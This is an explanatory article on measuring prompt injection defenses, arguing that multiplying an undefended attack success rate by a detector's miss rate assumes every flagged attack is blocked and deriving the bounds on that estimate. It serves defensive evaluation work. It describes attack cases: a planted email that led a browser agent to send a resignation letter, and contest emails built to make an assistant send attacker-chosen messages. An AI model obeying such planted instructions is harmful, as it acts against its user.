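# Estimating a defense's attack success rate by assuming every detected attack is blocked

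## Detectors, responses and attack success rates

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM). The attacker places instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, shared document or email, and the model follows them instead of the user's request. Developers defend against it partly with detectors, which classify incoming text as harmless or suspicious. Researchers often test a detector without the application it would protect. They can then estimate how often attacks would still succeed by multiplying the undefended success rate by the share of attacks the detector missed. This estimate assumes that the application stops every attack the detector catches. How safe that assumption is depends on what the application does after the detector flags an attack.

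### From a planted email to a final action

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that the company's own automated attacker found. Atlas is a web browser with an agent mode, in which an LLM reads pages, clicks and types for the user. The attacker planted an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the planted email and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

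Suppose the developers now put a separate detector between the inbox and the agent. The detector reads the email and computes a score for how much it resembles an attack. If the score passes a set threshold, the detector raises a flag. A flag changes nothing by itself. Some other part of the application has to respond to it, for instance by withholding the email, cutting out the suspicious text or warning the user. Then the agent acts, and the resignation letter either goes out or it doesn't. (In the real case, Dataconomy's *ChatGPT Atlas exploited with simple Google Docs tricks* (2025) reported that after a security update the agent itself recognised the planted email and flagged it to the user, so the response there was a warning.)

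An evaluator can count something different at each of these points. Counting flags requires only a set of labeled emails, some of them attacks and some harmless, and no agent. Judging the response means checking whether the attacker's text still reaches the agent in a usable form and whether the legitimate part of the email survives. The final action takes the most work to measure because it requires a working agent with a mailbox and tools, but the user cares about whether the letter went out and whether the out-of-office reply was written.

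*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports counts for most of this chain. The counts come from a public contest in which participants emailed a simulated assistant and tried to make it send a message with a recipient and content that the organisers had specified. The first phase drew about 371,000 submissions, and the assistant retrieved the attacker's email in about 362,000 of them. Detectors flagged roughly 183,000 emails and left 180,000 unflagged. Among the unflagged emails, the assistant called its email tool 7,200 times and got both the recipient and the content right 3,000 times. Among the flagged emails, it called the tool 34,000 times and got both right 21,400 times.

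That last figure is available because the organisers also recorded what the assistant did with flagged emails. Their scoring rule, however, counted every flagged email as a failed attack. The end-to-end success rate of under 1% therefore counts 21,400 cases as failures even though the assistant did what the attacker wanted. The rule is reasonable for a contest, but it amounts to assuming a perfect response to every flag. The counts also pool all the defenses in the phase, including one that only reformats the input and raises no flags, so they do not describe any single detector.

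### Rates and thresholds

The table below uses invented counts for a test of one detector on one email assistant.

| Emails | Total | Flagged | Not flagged | Attacker's goal achieved with no defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 200 | 150 | 50 | 80 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 30 | 970 | – |

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The baseline ASR, *A*, is the ASR of the same attacks on the same system with no defense. Here it is 80 out of 200, or 40%. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of all attack attempts that the detector flags, whether or not they would have succeeded. Here it is 150 out of 200, or 75%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of attack attempts that the detector misses, 1 − *d*, or 25%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags, here 30 out of 1,000, or 3%.

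The baseline ASR and the detection rate come from separate runs over the same 200 emails. The evaluator measures the baseline ASR by observing what the assistant does with the emails, and the detection rate by having the detector score them, which doesn't require the assistant. The table doesn't show how many emails would have worked and also went unflagged, and many published evaluations omit this number too.

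All the detector's rates depend on the decision threshold, the score above which it raises a flag. With a higher threshold, the invented detector might flag only 110 attack emails, but also only 4 harmless ones. A detection rate therefore means little without the FPR at the same threshold. Before the contest opened, Abdelnabi and colleagues set their classifiers' thresholds to keep the FPR below 5% on a calibration set.

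Some studies avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless inputs across all possible thresholds. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* that AUC is not enough, because a deployed detector has to use one particular threshold. In their tests, PromptGuard, a text classifier from Meta, had an AUC of 0.92 on a benchmark of seven language tasks but still flagged 89% of the clean samples. Attention Tracker, which looks for shifts in the model's attention away from the user's instruction, had a perfect AUC of 1.00 on a set of multiple-choice questions but missed 69% of the attacks. It ranked the attacks above the clean samples, but its threshold was too high.

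### Prevention and detection

Detection-based defenses classify the input and leave the model unchanged. Prevention-based defenses instead change how the system handles an attack, aiming to have the model complete the user's task even when the input contains an injected instruction. Simpler ones wrap untrusted text in delimiters or repeat the user's instruction after it. Others retrain the model. For example, SecAlign fine-tunes an LLM on desirable and undesirable responses to text containing injected instructions.

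According to *BASIS* (2026), a hardened prompt gives no signal when it fails, and most detectors do not estimate whether the target model would follow the injected instruction. For example, a detector can correctly flag an email containing an attack that the agent would have ignored.

The standard metrics follow this division. For prevention, Jia and colleagues use what they call the attack success value (ASV). Take a user's prompt *t*, an injected prompt *e*, and a separator *z* that the attacker places between them, such as a fake notice that the first task is finished. Let *f* be the defended model and *r* the correct answer to the injected task. Then, slightly simplifying their notation:

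ASV = average of U( f(t + z + e), r )

Here U is a score for how well the model's response completes the injected task. The task pairs include only those whose correct answers differ, so a response matching *r* is evidence that the model followed the attacker. The metric is called a value rather than a rate because some tasks, such as summarization, have graded scores, while others are scored as right or wrong. For tasks scored as right or wrong, the ASV is an ASR.

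For detection, let *x* be a clean piece of data and let D equal 1 when the detector raises a flag and 0 when it doesn't:

FNR = average of 1 − D( x + z + e )

This formula does not include the model *f*, so an evaluator can compute an FNR without running the application. The formula above it does not include the detector D.

The results are therefore hard to compare. Against an attack that combines several known tricks, on the multiple-choice benchmark, the SecAlign model had an ASV of 0.14, while Attention Tracker had an FNR of 0.69. But many attacks fail even without a defense, and the undefended Llama model on which that version of SecAlign builds had an ASV of only 0.46 under the same attack. Some of the attacks that Attention Tracker missed may also have failed, so the two figures don't show that SecAlign is about five times safer. Jia and colleagues also measure the side effects of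 the two kinds of defense differently. For prevention, they measure how well the defended model still does ordinary tasks (SecAlign's score fell from 0.65 to 0.48 on the seven-task benchmark), and for detection, they measure the FPR.

### Two sets of results for the same emails

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongPIBench*, tested both families on the same tasks with the same attack, which makes the mismatch easy to see. Their benchmark covers long documents: papers for peer review, résumés, code changes and email threads, with 100 synthetic instances of each. In the email task, an LLM summarizes a thread and drafts a response. The attacker impersonates an authority such as an IT administrator and tries to get a link of the attacker's choosing into the summary. The researchers put the detectors in one table and the prevention defenses in another. A selection of the email results, merged,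 looks like this:

| Defense | Family | FPR | FNR | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.97 |
| Delimiters | prevention | – | – | 0.90 |
| PromptLocate | prevention | – | – | 0.45 |
| MetaSecAlign 8B | prevention | – | – | 0.40 |
| Attention Tracker | detection | 0.43 | 0.21 | – |
| DataSentinel | detection | 0.77 | 0.14 | – |
| Prompt Guard | detection | 0.01 | 0.98 | – |

No row has an entry in all three columns. MetaSecAlign let 40% of the attacks succeed, while Attention Tracker missed 21% of them and flagged 43% of harmless threads, so there is no common scale for choosing between them.

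DataSentinel is the most informative entry because it was tested both alone, as a detector, and as the first stage of PromptLocate, which locates the injected text in a flagged input so that the system can delete it before the model reads the rest. DataSentinel alone missed 14% of the email attacks, yet 45% succeeded against the full pipeline. Even if every missed attack worked, at least 31 of every 100 attacks must have succeeded after being flagged. The gap is wider for peer review, where DataSentinel caught every attack and 56% still succeeded, although it also flagged every harmless paper, so its flags did not help distinguish attacks there. A detector's FNR can therefore be far below the ASR of the system that contains it.

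The researchers report an undefended email ASR of 0.97 in the defense results and 0.70 in the attack results, for what they describe as the same model and attack. With 100 instances, sampling error would not ordinarily produce a difference that large. The baseline ASR in this table is therefore uncertain, as is any calculation that starts from it.

The opposite pattern, a high FNR with a low ASR, is also possible. *pikit* (2026), a toolkit for testing injection defenses, reports that nine prevention defenses together cut the ASR on a high-risk set of attacks from 6.00% to 1.69%. It also includes three simple detectors, evaluated on 315 tainted and 315 harmless samples before any model reads them. The best detector caught 18% of the tainted samples, an FNR of 82%, with no false alarms. But about 94% of the attacks in the prevention test failed with no defense in place, so an attack the detector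 missed in this setting would usually have failed anyway.

### When both papers report an ASR

Papers on defending the same kind of system can also measure different outcomes. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents from a collection and places them in a model's input, which gives attackers an obvious way to inject text. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 118 papers on defending RAG systems and sorted them by what each paper's main metric measured. In 47 papers, it was the integrity of the system, for example whether an attacker could force a wrong answer or hijack an instruction. In 26, it was whether the system blocked access to restricted documents, and in 18, whether an auditor could show afterwards that someone had used a document collection. In 14, it was whether protected wording or personal details appeared in the model's output,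 in 7, whether source documents could be reconstructed by other routes, and in 6, a mathematical privacy bound or a statistical proxy.

ASR or a related integrity metric appeared in 61 of the 118 papers, across several of these groups. A low ASR could mean in one paper that injected instructions usually failed, and in another that attempts to extract personal data usually failed. In the survey's own experiment, two outcomes measured on the same responses differed widely. A filter that removed passages matching the protected sources cut long verbatim copying to 0.0%, but an attacker with three queries still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model.

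The survey also shows why a baseline matters. In an experiment on clinical notes, attackers tried to reconstruct text from its stored numerical representations and scored 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1 against the unprotected system. A near-zero score with the defense switched on would have reflected a weak attack and provided almost no evidence about the defense.

One way to compare detectors and prevention defenses on the same scale is to specify how the system responds to a detection and then run the whole system. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) does this in its evaluation platform. When a detector flags an input, the system returns a fixed rejection message. Otherwise, the model answers normally. The evaluator then scores the output for attack success, exactly as it does for a prevention defense.

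Assuming that every detected attack is blocked gives detectors an attack success rate (ASR), but *Semantic Overlays* (2026), which proposes a prevention defense, objects to treating it as equivalent to a prevention defense's ASR. A detector that blocks every input would have an ASR of 0%. In the PIArena results that the paper cites, averaged over two question-answering datasets, the prevention defense PISanitizer has an ASR of 11.0% and scores 89.5% on the user's task. The detector PromptGuard has an ASR of 21.0% and no task score under attack, because flagged inputs produce no answer. The objection seems right to me, since readers can compare these ASRs fairly only if they also know how much blocking interferes with the user's task.

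Running the whole system also requires a working application and a full set of attacks, and many detector evaluations record only what the detector flags. Their readers have a detection rate, a false positive rate and perhaps a baseline attack success rate (ASR) from a separate run. They need a way to turn the detection rate into a figure they can compare with the ASR of a prevention defense.

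## The formula and the reason for using it

The simplest way to turn a detection rate into an ASR is to multiply the baseline ASR by the share of attacks that the detector misses:

product estimate = A × (1 − d)

Suppose 60% of attacks succeed against an assistant with no defense, and a detector flags 80% of attacks. Out of 1,000 attacks, the detector flags 800 and misses 200. The estimate counts all 800 flagged attacks as failures and assumes that 60% of the 200 missed attacks succeed. That gives 120 successes out of 1,000, or an attack success rate of 0.60 × 0.20 = 12%.

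### What the multiplication assumes

With a detector in place, an attack can succeed because the detector missed it, or it can succeed in spite of a flag. The end-to-end ASR includes both:

end-to-end ASR = (1 − d) × (success rate of unflagged attacks) + d × (success rate of flagged attacks)

The product estimate sets the success rate of flagged attacks to zero and uses the baseline ASR as the success rate of unflagged attacks. This relies on ideal blocking, the assumption that every flagged attack fails and the assistant treats unflagged inputs as it did before. It also relies on the missed attacks being as effective, on average, as the full set of attacks. If the detector in the example tends to miss the most effective attacks, 150 of the 200 it misses might succeed instead of 120.

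Both rates also have to come from the same attacks on the same system. *AgentRedBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents connected to online business services, measures them on different attacks. Its baseline ASR comes from 215 scenarios and ranges from 32% to 81% across eight models, while its detection rates come from a separate set of 133 attacks. If a detector caught 80% of attacks, the product estimate would be about 6% for the most resistant model and 16% for the least resistant, but neither estimate would be very reliable if the 80% came from different attacks. *AgentRedBench* switches on its own detector and reruns the scenarios in which an attack succeeded at least once, rather than multiplying the two rates.

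A fuller formula appears in *RePAIR* (2026), which deals with backdoors in models that label each region of an image. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that an attacker builds into a model and sets off with a trigger. The defense has to locate the trigger's effect and then repair it. In words, the paper's bound is:

defended ASR ≤ baseline ASR × [miss rate + (1 − miss rate) × repair failure rate] + new errors

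If repair always works and the defense causes no new errors, the remaining ASR is the baseline ASR times the miss rate. *RePAIR* computes this miss rate only over cases where the attack works without a defense, so the result is the ideal-blocking ASR, A × (1 − r), where *r* is the share of successful attacks that the detector flags. It equals the product estimate only if the detector catches successful attacks at the same rate as attacks in general.

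### Published uses

The multiplication appeared in work on image classifiers before the recent papers on prompt injection. In *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021) tested a detector against AutoAttack. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks that change an image's pixels slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. They multiplied the ASR by the detector's FNR and called the result the attack success rate under detection. In one setting, AutoAttack fooled the classifier on 49.6% of images and the detector missed 22.7% of those, which gives 11.3%.

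They chose this formula because robust accuracy, the standard measure in that field, measures how well a network classifies manipulated images, whereas their method rejects such images. In a follow-up paper, *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) say they also want a more realistic view of the attacks' practical impact. The miss rate in that paper covers only images that fooled the classifier, so the product is again A × (1 − r).

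Among the papers on language models, *BASIS* uses the same quantity for injected prompts. It defines "breach recall" as the share of successful attacks that the defense rejects, so the defended ASR is the baseline ASR times one minus breach recall. *Voluntary Servitude* (Zendel, Levy and colleagues, 2026) multiplies an unfiltered success rate of 66.0% by 54%, the share of attack texts that a detector let through, and reports 35.7%.

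Other evaluators apply ideal blocking case by case, so they don't need to multiply. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) tests the defense on 750 attacks that had already succeeded without it. The evaluators still count every attack the defense fails to intercept as a success, then divide the number of successes by the total number of cases in the original test.

Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) used a similar method in *LlamaFirewall*, which presents Meta's open-source set of security tools for agents. They took public records of ten models working through AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 agent tasks with attacks, and reclassified a successful attack as defended if a scanner flagged its record. Counted this way, PromptGuard 2, which scans incoming text, lowered the ASR from 17.6% to 7.5%. AlignmentCheck, which uses a second LLM to audit the agent's reasoning and actions, lowered it to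 2.9%, and the two together lowered it to 1.75%. As stated, the rule counts a flag anywhere in the record, even one raised after the harmful action.

Some papers leave out the baseline. *AttackEval* (2026) defines ASR as the share of prompts that get past the defense and reach the model. In one of its tests, *CommandSans* (2025), which deletes instructions from the outputs of an agent's tools, counts an attack as successful if any injected instruction remains in any output. Both definitions amount to setting A to 100%. In the 60% example they would give 20% instead of 12%, because they count a missed attack as a success even if the model would have ignored it.

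The multiplication is also useful for planning. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example with several layers of defense. Its detection rates are assumed rather than measured, and it labels the results illustrative. For instructions hidden in retrieved documents, 80% of attacks get past the model alone. An input classifier lowers this to 76%, an output filter to 42%, and a design that keeps untrusted text in a separate, quarantined LLM to 4.2%. The calculation assumes that the layers fail independently.

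The LlamaFirewall results allow a rough check of that assumption. PromptGuard 2 missed about 43% of the successful attacks and AlignmentCheck missed about 16%. If their misses were independent, the two together would have missed about 7%, giving an ASR of 1.2%. The reported ASR of 1.75% is almost 50% higher, so the two scanners tended to miss the same attacks. Multiplying the separate miss rates would therefore have overstated how well the scanners work together.

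### The case for separating detection from cleanup

The two papers on AutoAttack don't mention cleanup, the step that makes a flagged input safe, because rejecting an image leaves nothing to clean. Developers have more choices with flagged text. The defense in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) deletes the words its detector marks as injected, and the developer can turn off deletion but keep detection running. In the LlamaFirewall design, the application drops a flagged web page from the agent's context, or halts the agent if AlignmentCheck raises the flag. *AgentArmor* (2025) rejects the whole task. A developer could often try several of these responses with the same detector and get a different end-to-end ASR from each.

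A poor response to detected attacks can also make a good detector look bad. For the emails that Liu and colleagues tested, DataSentinel's product estimate is 14%, but the PromptLocate pipeline, which relies on DataSentinel's flags, has an ASR of 45%.

*Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) traces a similar gap to a design choice. The attacks in that paper plant trigger words in a text classifier's training data. An earlier defense, BFClass, was good at finding the triggers but did worse than expected end to end. To avoid false positives, it removed a training example only if taking out the suspected trigger changed the model's prediction, so it removed fewer than 47% of the triggers it had detected. A reader who saw only the end-to-end figures might have concluded that BFClass was bad at finding triggers.

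If every detected attack is assumed to be blocked, differences like these disappear and only differences in detection remain. This is a reason to assume ideal blocking when comparing detectors, whether or not it predicts real results well. *MemAudit* (2026), which looks for poisoned entries in an agent's stored memory, gives a similar reason for a different procedure. Every method it compares removes the same number of memories "for fair comparison" before the agent repeats its tasks. This makes the amount of cleanup equal without assuming that the cleanup works.

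The procedure in *MemAudit* also shows that a fair comparison doesn't require a perfect response. Suppose the response stops 70% of the flagged attacks that would have succeeded, regardless of which detector flagged them. With a 60% baseline, a detector that catches 80% of attacks leaves an ASR of 26%, and one that catches 90% leaves 22%, so the better detector still has the lower ASR. With perfect blocking the figures would be 12% and 6%, which makes the better detector look twice as good when the real difference is fairly small. The advantage of assuming perfect blocking is that nobody has to measure how often the response works.

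The separation makes less sense when cleanup depends on the detector's output. An application can delete the attack and keep the rest of the document if the detector marks individual words, but not if it gives a single verdict on the whole document. Blocking the entire input can amount to a denial of service, as *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) points out. Ideal blocking gives both detectors the same credit if they flag the same attacks. *CausalArmor* (2026) treats the dependence more openly by stating effective sanitization as an assumption of its analysis, separate from the threshold that decides when to sanitize. It then offers evidence that the untrusted text loses its influence on the agent after cleanup.

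### Cost

The stronger reason for using the formula in practice is probably that it requires fewer agent runs. An evaluator runs the undefended agent once over the attacks to get the baseline. Each new detector then only has to score the stored texts, and changing the threshold doesn't require scoring them again. Testing five detectors at four thresholds each on 1,000 attacks would take 20,000 agent runs end to end. With the formula, it takes 1,000 agent runs and 5,000 detector scores. Chennabasappa and colleagues avoided even the 1,000 runs by using records that other people had already made public.

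This saving comes from assuming that every detected attack is blocked, and it doesn't depend on multiplying averages. An evaluator who has kept the result of each undefended attack can count the successful ones that the detector missed, as *Beyond Direct Access* does, with no extra work. Unlike the product estimate, this count doesn't assume that missed attacks succeed as often as attacks overall. The product estimate is mainly useful to readers of published papers, who usually have only the two overall rates.

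### What the scale adds

The formula adds nothing to a comparison of detectors on a fixed set of attacks. With a 60% baseline, hypothetical detectors that catch 70%, 80% and 90% of attacks get estimates of 18%, 12% and 6%. With a 10% baseline, they get 3%, 2% and 1%. In both cases, the estimates rank the detectors in the same order as their detection rates and are in the same proportions as their miss rates. Lorenz and colleagues write when they introduce the formula that "ASR is only a scaling factor for the FNR." An evaluator who wants to measure only detection can report just the detection rate and the false positive rate at the same threshold.

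The baseline shows how much the difference matters. Ten extra percentage points of detection prevent 60 successes per 1,000 attacks in the first case and 10 in the second. If the better detector is slow or expensive, this could decide whether it is worth using.

The baseline matters more when it varies, as it does between attacks. In the AutoAttack tests, the researchers limited how far the attack could change each pixel. These are the results for one of their detectors on small photographs, in percent:

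| Largest change per pixel | Baseline ASR | FNR | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4/255 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2/255 | 93.1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 1/255 | 49.6 | 22.7 | 11.3 |
| 0.5/255 | 12.3 | 46.7 | 5.8 |

Large changes almost always fool the classifier, but the detector catches them. The smallest changes often get past the detector but rarely fool the classifier. An attacker does best in between, at 1/255, which neither the ASR nor the FNR shows by itself. The follow-up paper by Lorenz and colleagues also uses the product to compare attacks. On the same kind of photographs, AutoAttack and an older attack called DeepFool both fooled the undefended classifier every time. One version of the detector missed 53% of the DeepFool images but none of the AutoAttack images.

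The product also puts detectors on roughly the same scale as prevention defenses. In *pikit*, the baseline is 6% and the best detector catches 18% of attacks, which gives an estimate of 4.9%, compared with 1.69% for the prevention defenses. The prevention defenses look clearly better, which is hard to see from the separate metrics, although the two sets of attacks may not be identical even though both come from the toolkit's high-risk group.

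For the *LongPIBench* emails, the same calculation gives an estimated ASR of 20% for Attention Tracker and 82% for PIShield, a detector that flagged no harmless emails but missed 85% of the attacks. MetaSecAlign's ASR of 40% was measured by running the defended model, so it includes any failures that occurred. Attention Tracker's estimate is half of MetaSecAlign's ASR, but it assumes that every detected attack is blocked and leaves out the detector's many false alarms.

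## What the number bounds, and in which direction

Attention Tracker's 20% estimate assumes that every flagged attack fails, which is the best case for the defense. The success rate in that case could be higher or lower than 20%, because the attacks the detector misses may succeed more or less often than attacks in general. To calculate it, an evaluator also has to know how many of the attacks that work without a defense escape the detector.

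### Successful attacks that go unflagged

Suppose an evaluator records two facts about every attack: whether it succeeds with no defense, and whether the detector flags it. Under ideal blocking, only attacks that succeed undefended and go unflagged still succeed. A share *A* of all attacks succeed undefended, and the detector flags a share *r* of those, which leaves

ideal-blocking ASR = A × (1 − r)

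This is a count, so it needs no assumption about which attacks the detector tends to catch. Subtracting the product estimate from it gives the estimate's error:

A × (1 − r) − A × (1 − d) = A × (d − r)

If the detector catches successful attacks more often than attacks overall, the product estimate is too high.

The error is also a covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. For each attack, let *s* be 1 if it succeeds undefended and 0 if it fails, and let *f* be 1 if the detector flags it and 0 if not. The average of *s* is A and the average of *f* is d. The average of s × f is the share of attacks that succeed undefended and also draw a flag, which is A × r. The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, or A × r − A × d, so

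ideal-blocking ASR = A × (1 − d) − cov(s, f)

The ideal-blocking ASR equals the product estimate minus the covariance between success and detection, so the product estimate is exact only when the two are uncorrelated.

The earlier example had 1,000 attacks, of which 600 succeed undefended and 800 draw a flag. Here are five invented detectors that all fit those totals:

| Successful attacks flagged (of 600) | Failed attacks flagged (of 400) | Covariance | Successful attacks missed | Ideal-blocking ASR |
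|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 200 | 0.12 | 0 | 0% |
| 560 | 240 | 0.08 | 40 | 4% |
| 480 | 320 | 0 | 120 | 12% |
| 420 | 380 | −0.06 | 180 | 18% |
| 400 | 400 | −0.08 | 200 | 20% |

All five detectors have a detection rate of 80% and a product estimate of 12%. A buyer who saw only those two figures would have no reason to prefer the detector that leaves a 4% attack success rate over the one that leaves 18%.

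The detectors differ because flagging an attack that would have failed raises the detection rate without preventing a successful attack. If *q* is the share of failed attacks that the detector flags, the covariance is A × (1 − A) × (r − q). Raising *q* while *r* stays fixed lowers the product estimate but doesn't change the ideal-blocking ASR.

*Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (2026) compares a detector called AScope with LlamaFirewall's AlignmentCheck on 645 records of attacked AgentDojo runs. The attack achieved its goal in 288 of them. The two detectors disagreed on 46 records, and in all 46 the attack had failed and only AScope had raised a flag. They therefore caught the same successful attacks and have the same ideal-blocking ASR. But AScope's detection rate over all 645 attacks is about 7 points higher, which would make its product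 estimate about 3 points lower. The paper avoids this discrepancy by treating a record as positive only if the attack succeeded. The share of positives a detector flags is then *r* rather than *d*, and AScope's 46 extra flags count as false alarms.

In practice the covariance can have either sign. On one set of 500 attacks in *BASIS*, the product estimate is higher than the ideal-blocking ASR for a text classifier called ProtectAI (2.7% versus 0.4%) and lower for a detector that queries a separate LLM (3.2% versus 5.2%). In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), missed and caught attacks succeeded at about the same rate, so the covariance was close to zero.

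### What the two totals allow

Most readers have only *A* and *d*, but these still set limits on the ideal-blocking ASR. The detector flags a share *d* of the attacks. Even if every flag falls on an attack that would have worked, at least A − d of the attacks remain both successful and unflagged. If *d* is larger than *A*, that figure is negative and the limit is zero. In the other direction, the attacks that still succeed are all among those that succeeded undefended, and they are all among those the detector missed. Their share can't exceed either group's share, so

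max(0, A − d) ≤ ideal-blocking ASR ≤ min(A, 1 − d)

These limits follow from the Fréchet inequalities, which bound how often two events can coincide when only their separate probabilities are known. With 600 successes and 800 flags, the limits are 0% and 20%, and the table shows that both are possible. Narrowing the range requires more information about individual attacks.

The distance between the limits equals the smallest of A, 1 − A, d and 1 − d. The totals therefore say most when one of the rates is close to 0% or 100%, and least when both are near 50%, where the ideal-blocking ASR could be anything from 0% to 50%. For some of the results already mentioned, the limits are as follows, in percent:

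| Detector and attacks | A | d | Product estimate | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield, *LongPIBench* emails | 97 | 15 | 82 | 82 to 85 |
| Attention Tracker, *LongPIBench* emails | 97 | 79 | 20 | 18 to 21 |
| ProtectAI, *BASIS* | 35.6 | 92.4 | 2.7 | 0 to 7.6 |
| Best detector in *pikit* | 6 | 18 | 4.9 | 0 to 6 |

When nearly every attack works, the detector's miss rate on successful attacks must be close to its overall miss rate. The estimate for Attention Tracker can therefore be off by only a point or two if the 97% baseline is right. With the 70% baseline that Liu and colleagues report elsewhere for the same model and attack, the estimate falls to 15% and the possible range widens to 0–21%. An unreliable baseline can thus cause more error than not knowing how detection correlates with attack success.

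The *pikit* row has the opposite problem. The detector flags 18% of the attacks and only 6% of attacks work, so it might catch all of the working ones or none of them. If every detected attack is blocked, the attack success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 6%. These figures therefore don't show whether the detector is worse than the toolkit's prevention defenses, which left 1.69%. The gap between the estimate and the prevention figure depends entirely on the assumption that the detector catches working attacks as rarely as it catches the others.

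These limits treat *A* and *d* as exact. If the evaluator estimated them from a few hundred attacks, sampling error widens the range at both ends.

### When a test mixes kinds of attack

Success and detection can be correlated across a set of attacks even when they are uncorrelated within each kind of attack. Suppose that half of 1,000 attacks are polite requests written to look like ordinary office email, and the other half are crude commands to ignore all previous instructions. The polite attacks succeed 90% of the time, and the detector flags 20% of those that would succeed and 20% of those that would fail. The crude attacks succeed 10% of the time, and the detector flags them all.

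| Family | Attacks | Succeed undefended | Flagged | Successful and missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 500 | 450 | 100 | 360 |
| Crude | 500 | 50 | 500 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 600 | 360 |

From the totals, the baseline ASR is 50% and the detection rate is 60%, so the product estimate is 50% × 40% = 20%. This is 16 points below the ideal-blocking ASR of 36%, even though success and detection are independent within each family. The gap arises because the polite family has an above-average success rate and a below-average detection rate, while the crude family has the reverse. In general, the covariance over a whole test is the average covariance within the families plus the covariance between the families' rates. Here the within-family part is zero. The between-family part is (0.9 − 0.5) × (0.2 − 0.6) = −0.16, calculated from the polite family's rates, and the crude family's rates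 give the same value.

Multiplying within each family and then averaging the results corrects the error. This gives 72% for the polite attacks and 0% for the crude ones, which average to the correct 36%. It also tightens the limits to 70% and 80% for the polite family and zero for the crude family, so the rate for the whole test must lie between 35% and 40%. The pooled estimate of 20% is outside that range, so the rates for each family are enough to rule it out, without the outcomes of individual attacks.

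In the AutoAttack results, pooling across sizes of pixel change exaggerates the remaining risk for small photographs but barely affects it for larger ones. Lorenz and colleagues measured the baseline ASR and the detector's miss rate separately for five sizes of change. For small photographs, the ASR averages 71% and the miss rate averages 15%, and multiplying those averages gives 10.7%. The average of the five separate products is only 4.5%, because the changes that the detector misses most often are also the least likely to fool the classifier. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs, the two methods give 24.5% and 24.3%. Pooling made almost no difference there, although the miss rate varied from under 1% to nearly 44%, because the baseline ASR stayed between 96.9% and 100% at every size.

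Reliability engineers met a similar problem when they ran several separately written versions of the same program, hoping they would fail independently. In experiments, the versions often failed together, so the combined system was better than a single version but much worse than the product of their failure rates had suggested. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue for applying the same probabilistic approach to security, including intrusion detection. In a prompt injection test, the model's own resistance and the detector are two barriers, and the product estimate treats their failures as independent. Splitting the attacks into families removes only the part of the dependence that follows the evaluator's categories. Within a family such as polite attacks, the more skillfully written ones might be both more persuasive to the model and harder to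 detect.

### A lower bound on the attack success rate

The direction of the bound becomes clear if the evaluator keeps ideal blocking's assumption about unflagged inputs and gives up the one about flagged attacks. The attacks that succeeded undefended and went unflagged still succeed, which accounts for A × (1 − r). Some flagged attacks may succeed as well, if the response to the flag is weak. Their share can be zero but not negative, so

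end-to-end ASR ≥ A × (1 − r)

The ideal-blocking ASR is therefore a lower bound on the end-to-end ASR, and the defense can lower the ASR from its baseline by at most A × r. For the detector that flags 560 of the 600 successful attacks, the ASR with the defense running is at least 4%, a drop of at most 56 points. How close a real system comes to these bounds depends on the cleanup.

Without information about the correlation between detection and attack success, the product estimate could be above or below the end-to-end ASR. If the response stops a share *c* of the flagged attacks that would have succeeded, and never helps an attack that would have failed, the end-to-end ASR is A × (1 − r × c). The product estimate is A × (1 − d), so it is at or below the end-to-end ASR whenever r × c is no larger than *d*. A detector that catches successful attacks no more often than attacks in general (*r*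 ≤ *d*) always meets this condition, because *c* can't exceed 1. For the detector that flags 560 successes, *r* is 93% and *d* is 80%, so the estimate of 12% is too low if the response stops fewer than about 86% of the flagged successes, and too high if it stops more.

Given only the baseline attack success rate A and the detection rate d, the only lower bound that always holds is max(0, A − d). This bound is zero whenever d is at least as high as A, as it usually is for a detector worth considering.

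Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, uses the case-by-case count. In Shavit's system, an LLM reads the user's request once and lists the tools and, where possible, the arguments that the task should need. Ordinary code then compares each of the agent's tool calls with that plan. Shavit replayed public AgentDojo records of an older agent built on GPT-4o and counted an attack as successful if it had worked in the original run and the audit would not have flagged its first malicious call. By this count, the audit lowered the ASR from 45.7% to 3.3% on 76 test tasks. The count assumes that the system withholds every flagged call and that the agent finds no other route to the attacker's goal. Shavit says that replay "overstates security" because a live agent might find one.

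A lower bound on ASR is better suited to ruling a defense out than to choosing the best one. AgentDojo's developers published complete runs of the tool filter, a defense that chooses the permitted tools before the agent starts, and its ASR on the same tasks is 6.5%. Shavit's full audit has a replay ASR of 2.0%, measured at the first harmful step. That doesn't show that the audit is safer, because 2.0% is close to the least that could get through, while 6.5% includes whatever went wrong in the live runs. Shavit therefore doesn't claim that the audit beats the tool filter. A simpler version of the audit, which checks only whether a tool is in the plan, has a replay ASR of 9.6% even assuming perfect blocking. Live runs would be unlikely to put it ahead of the tool filter, although the 95% intervals overlap.

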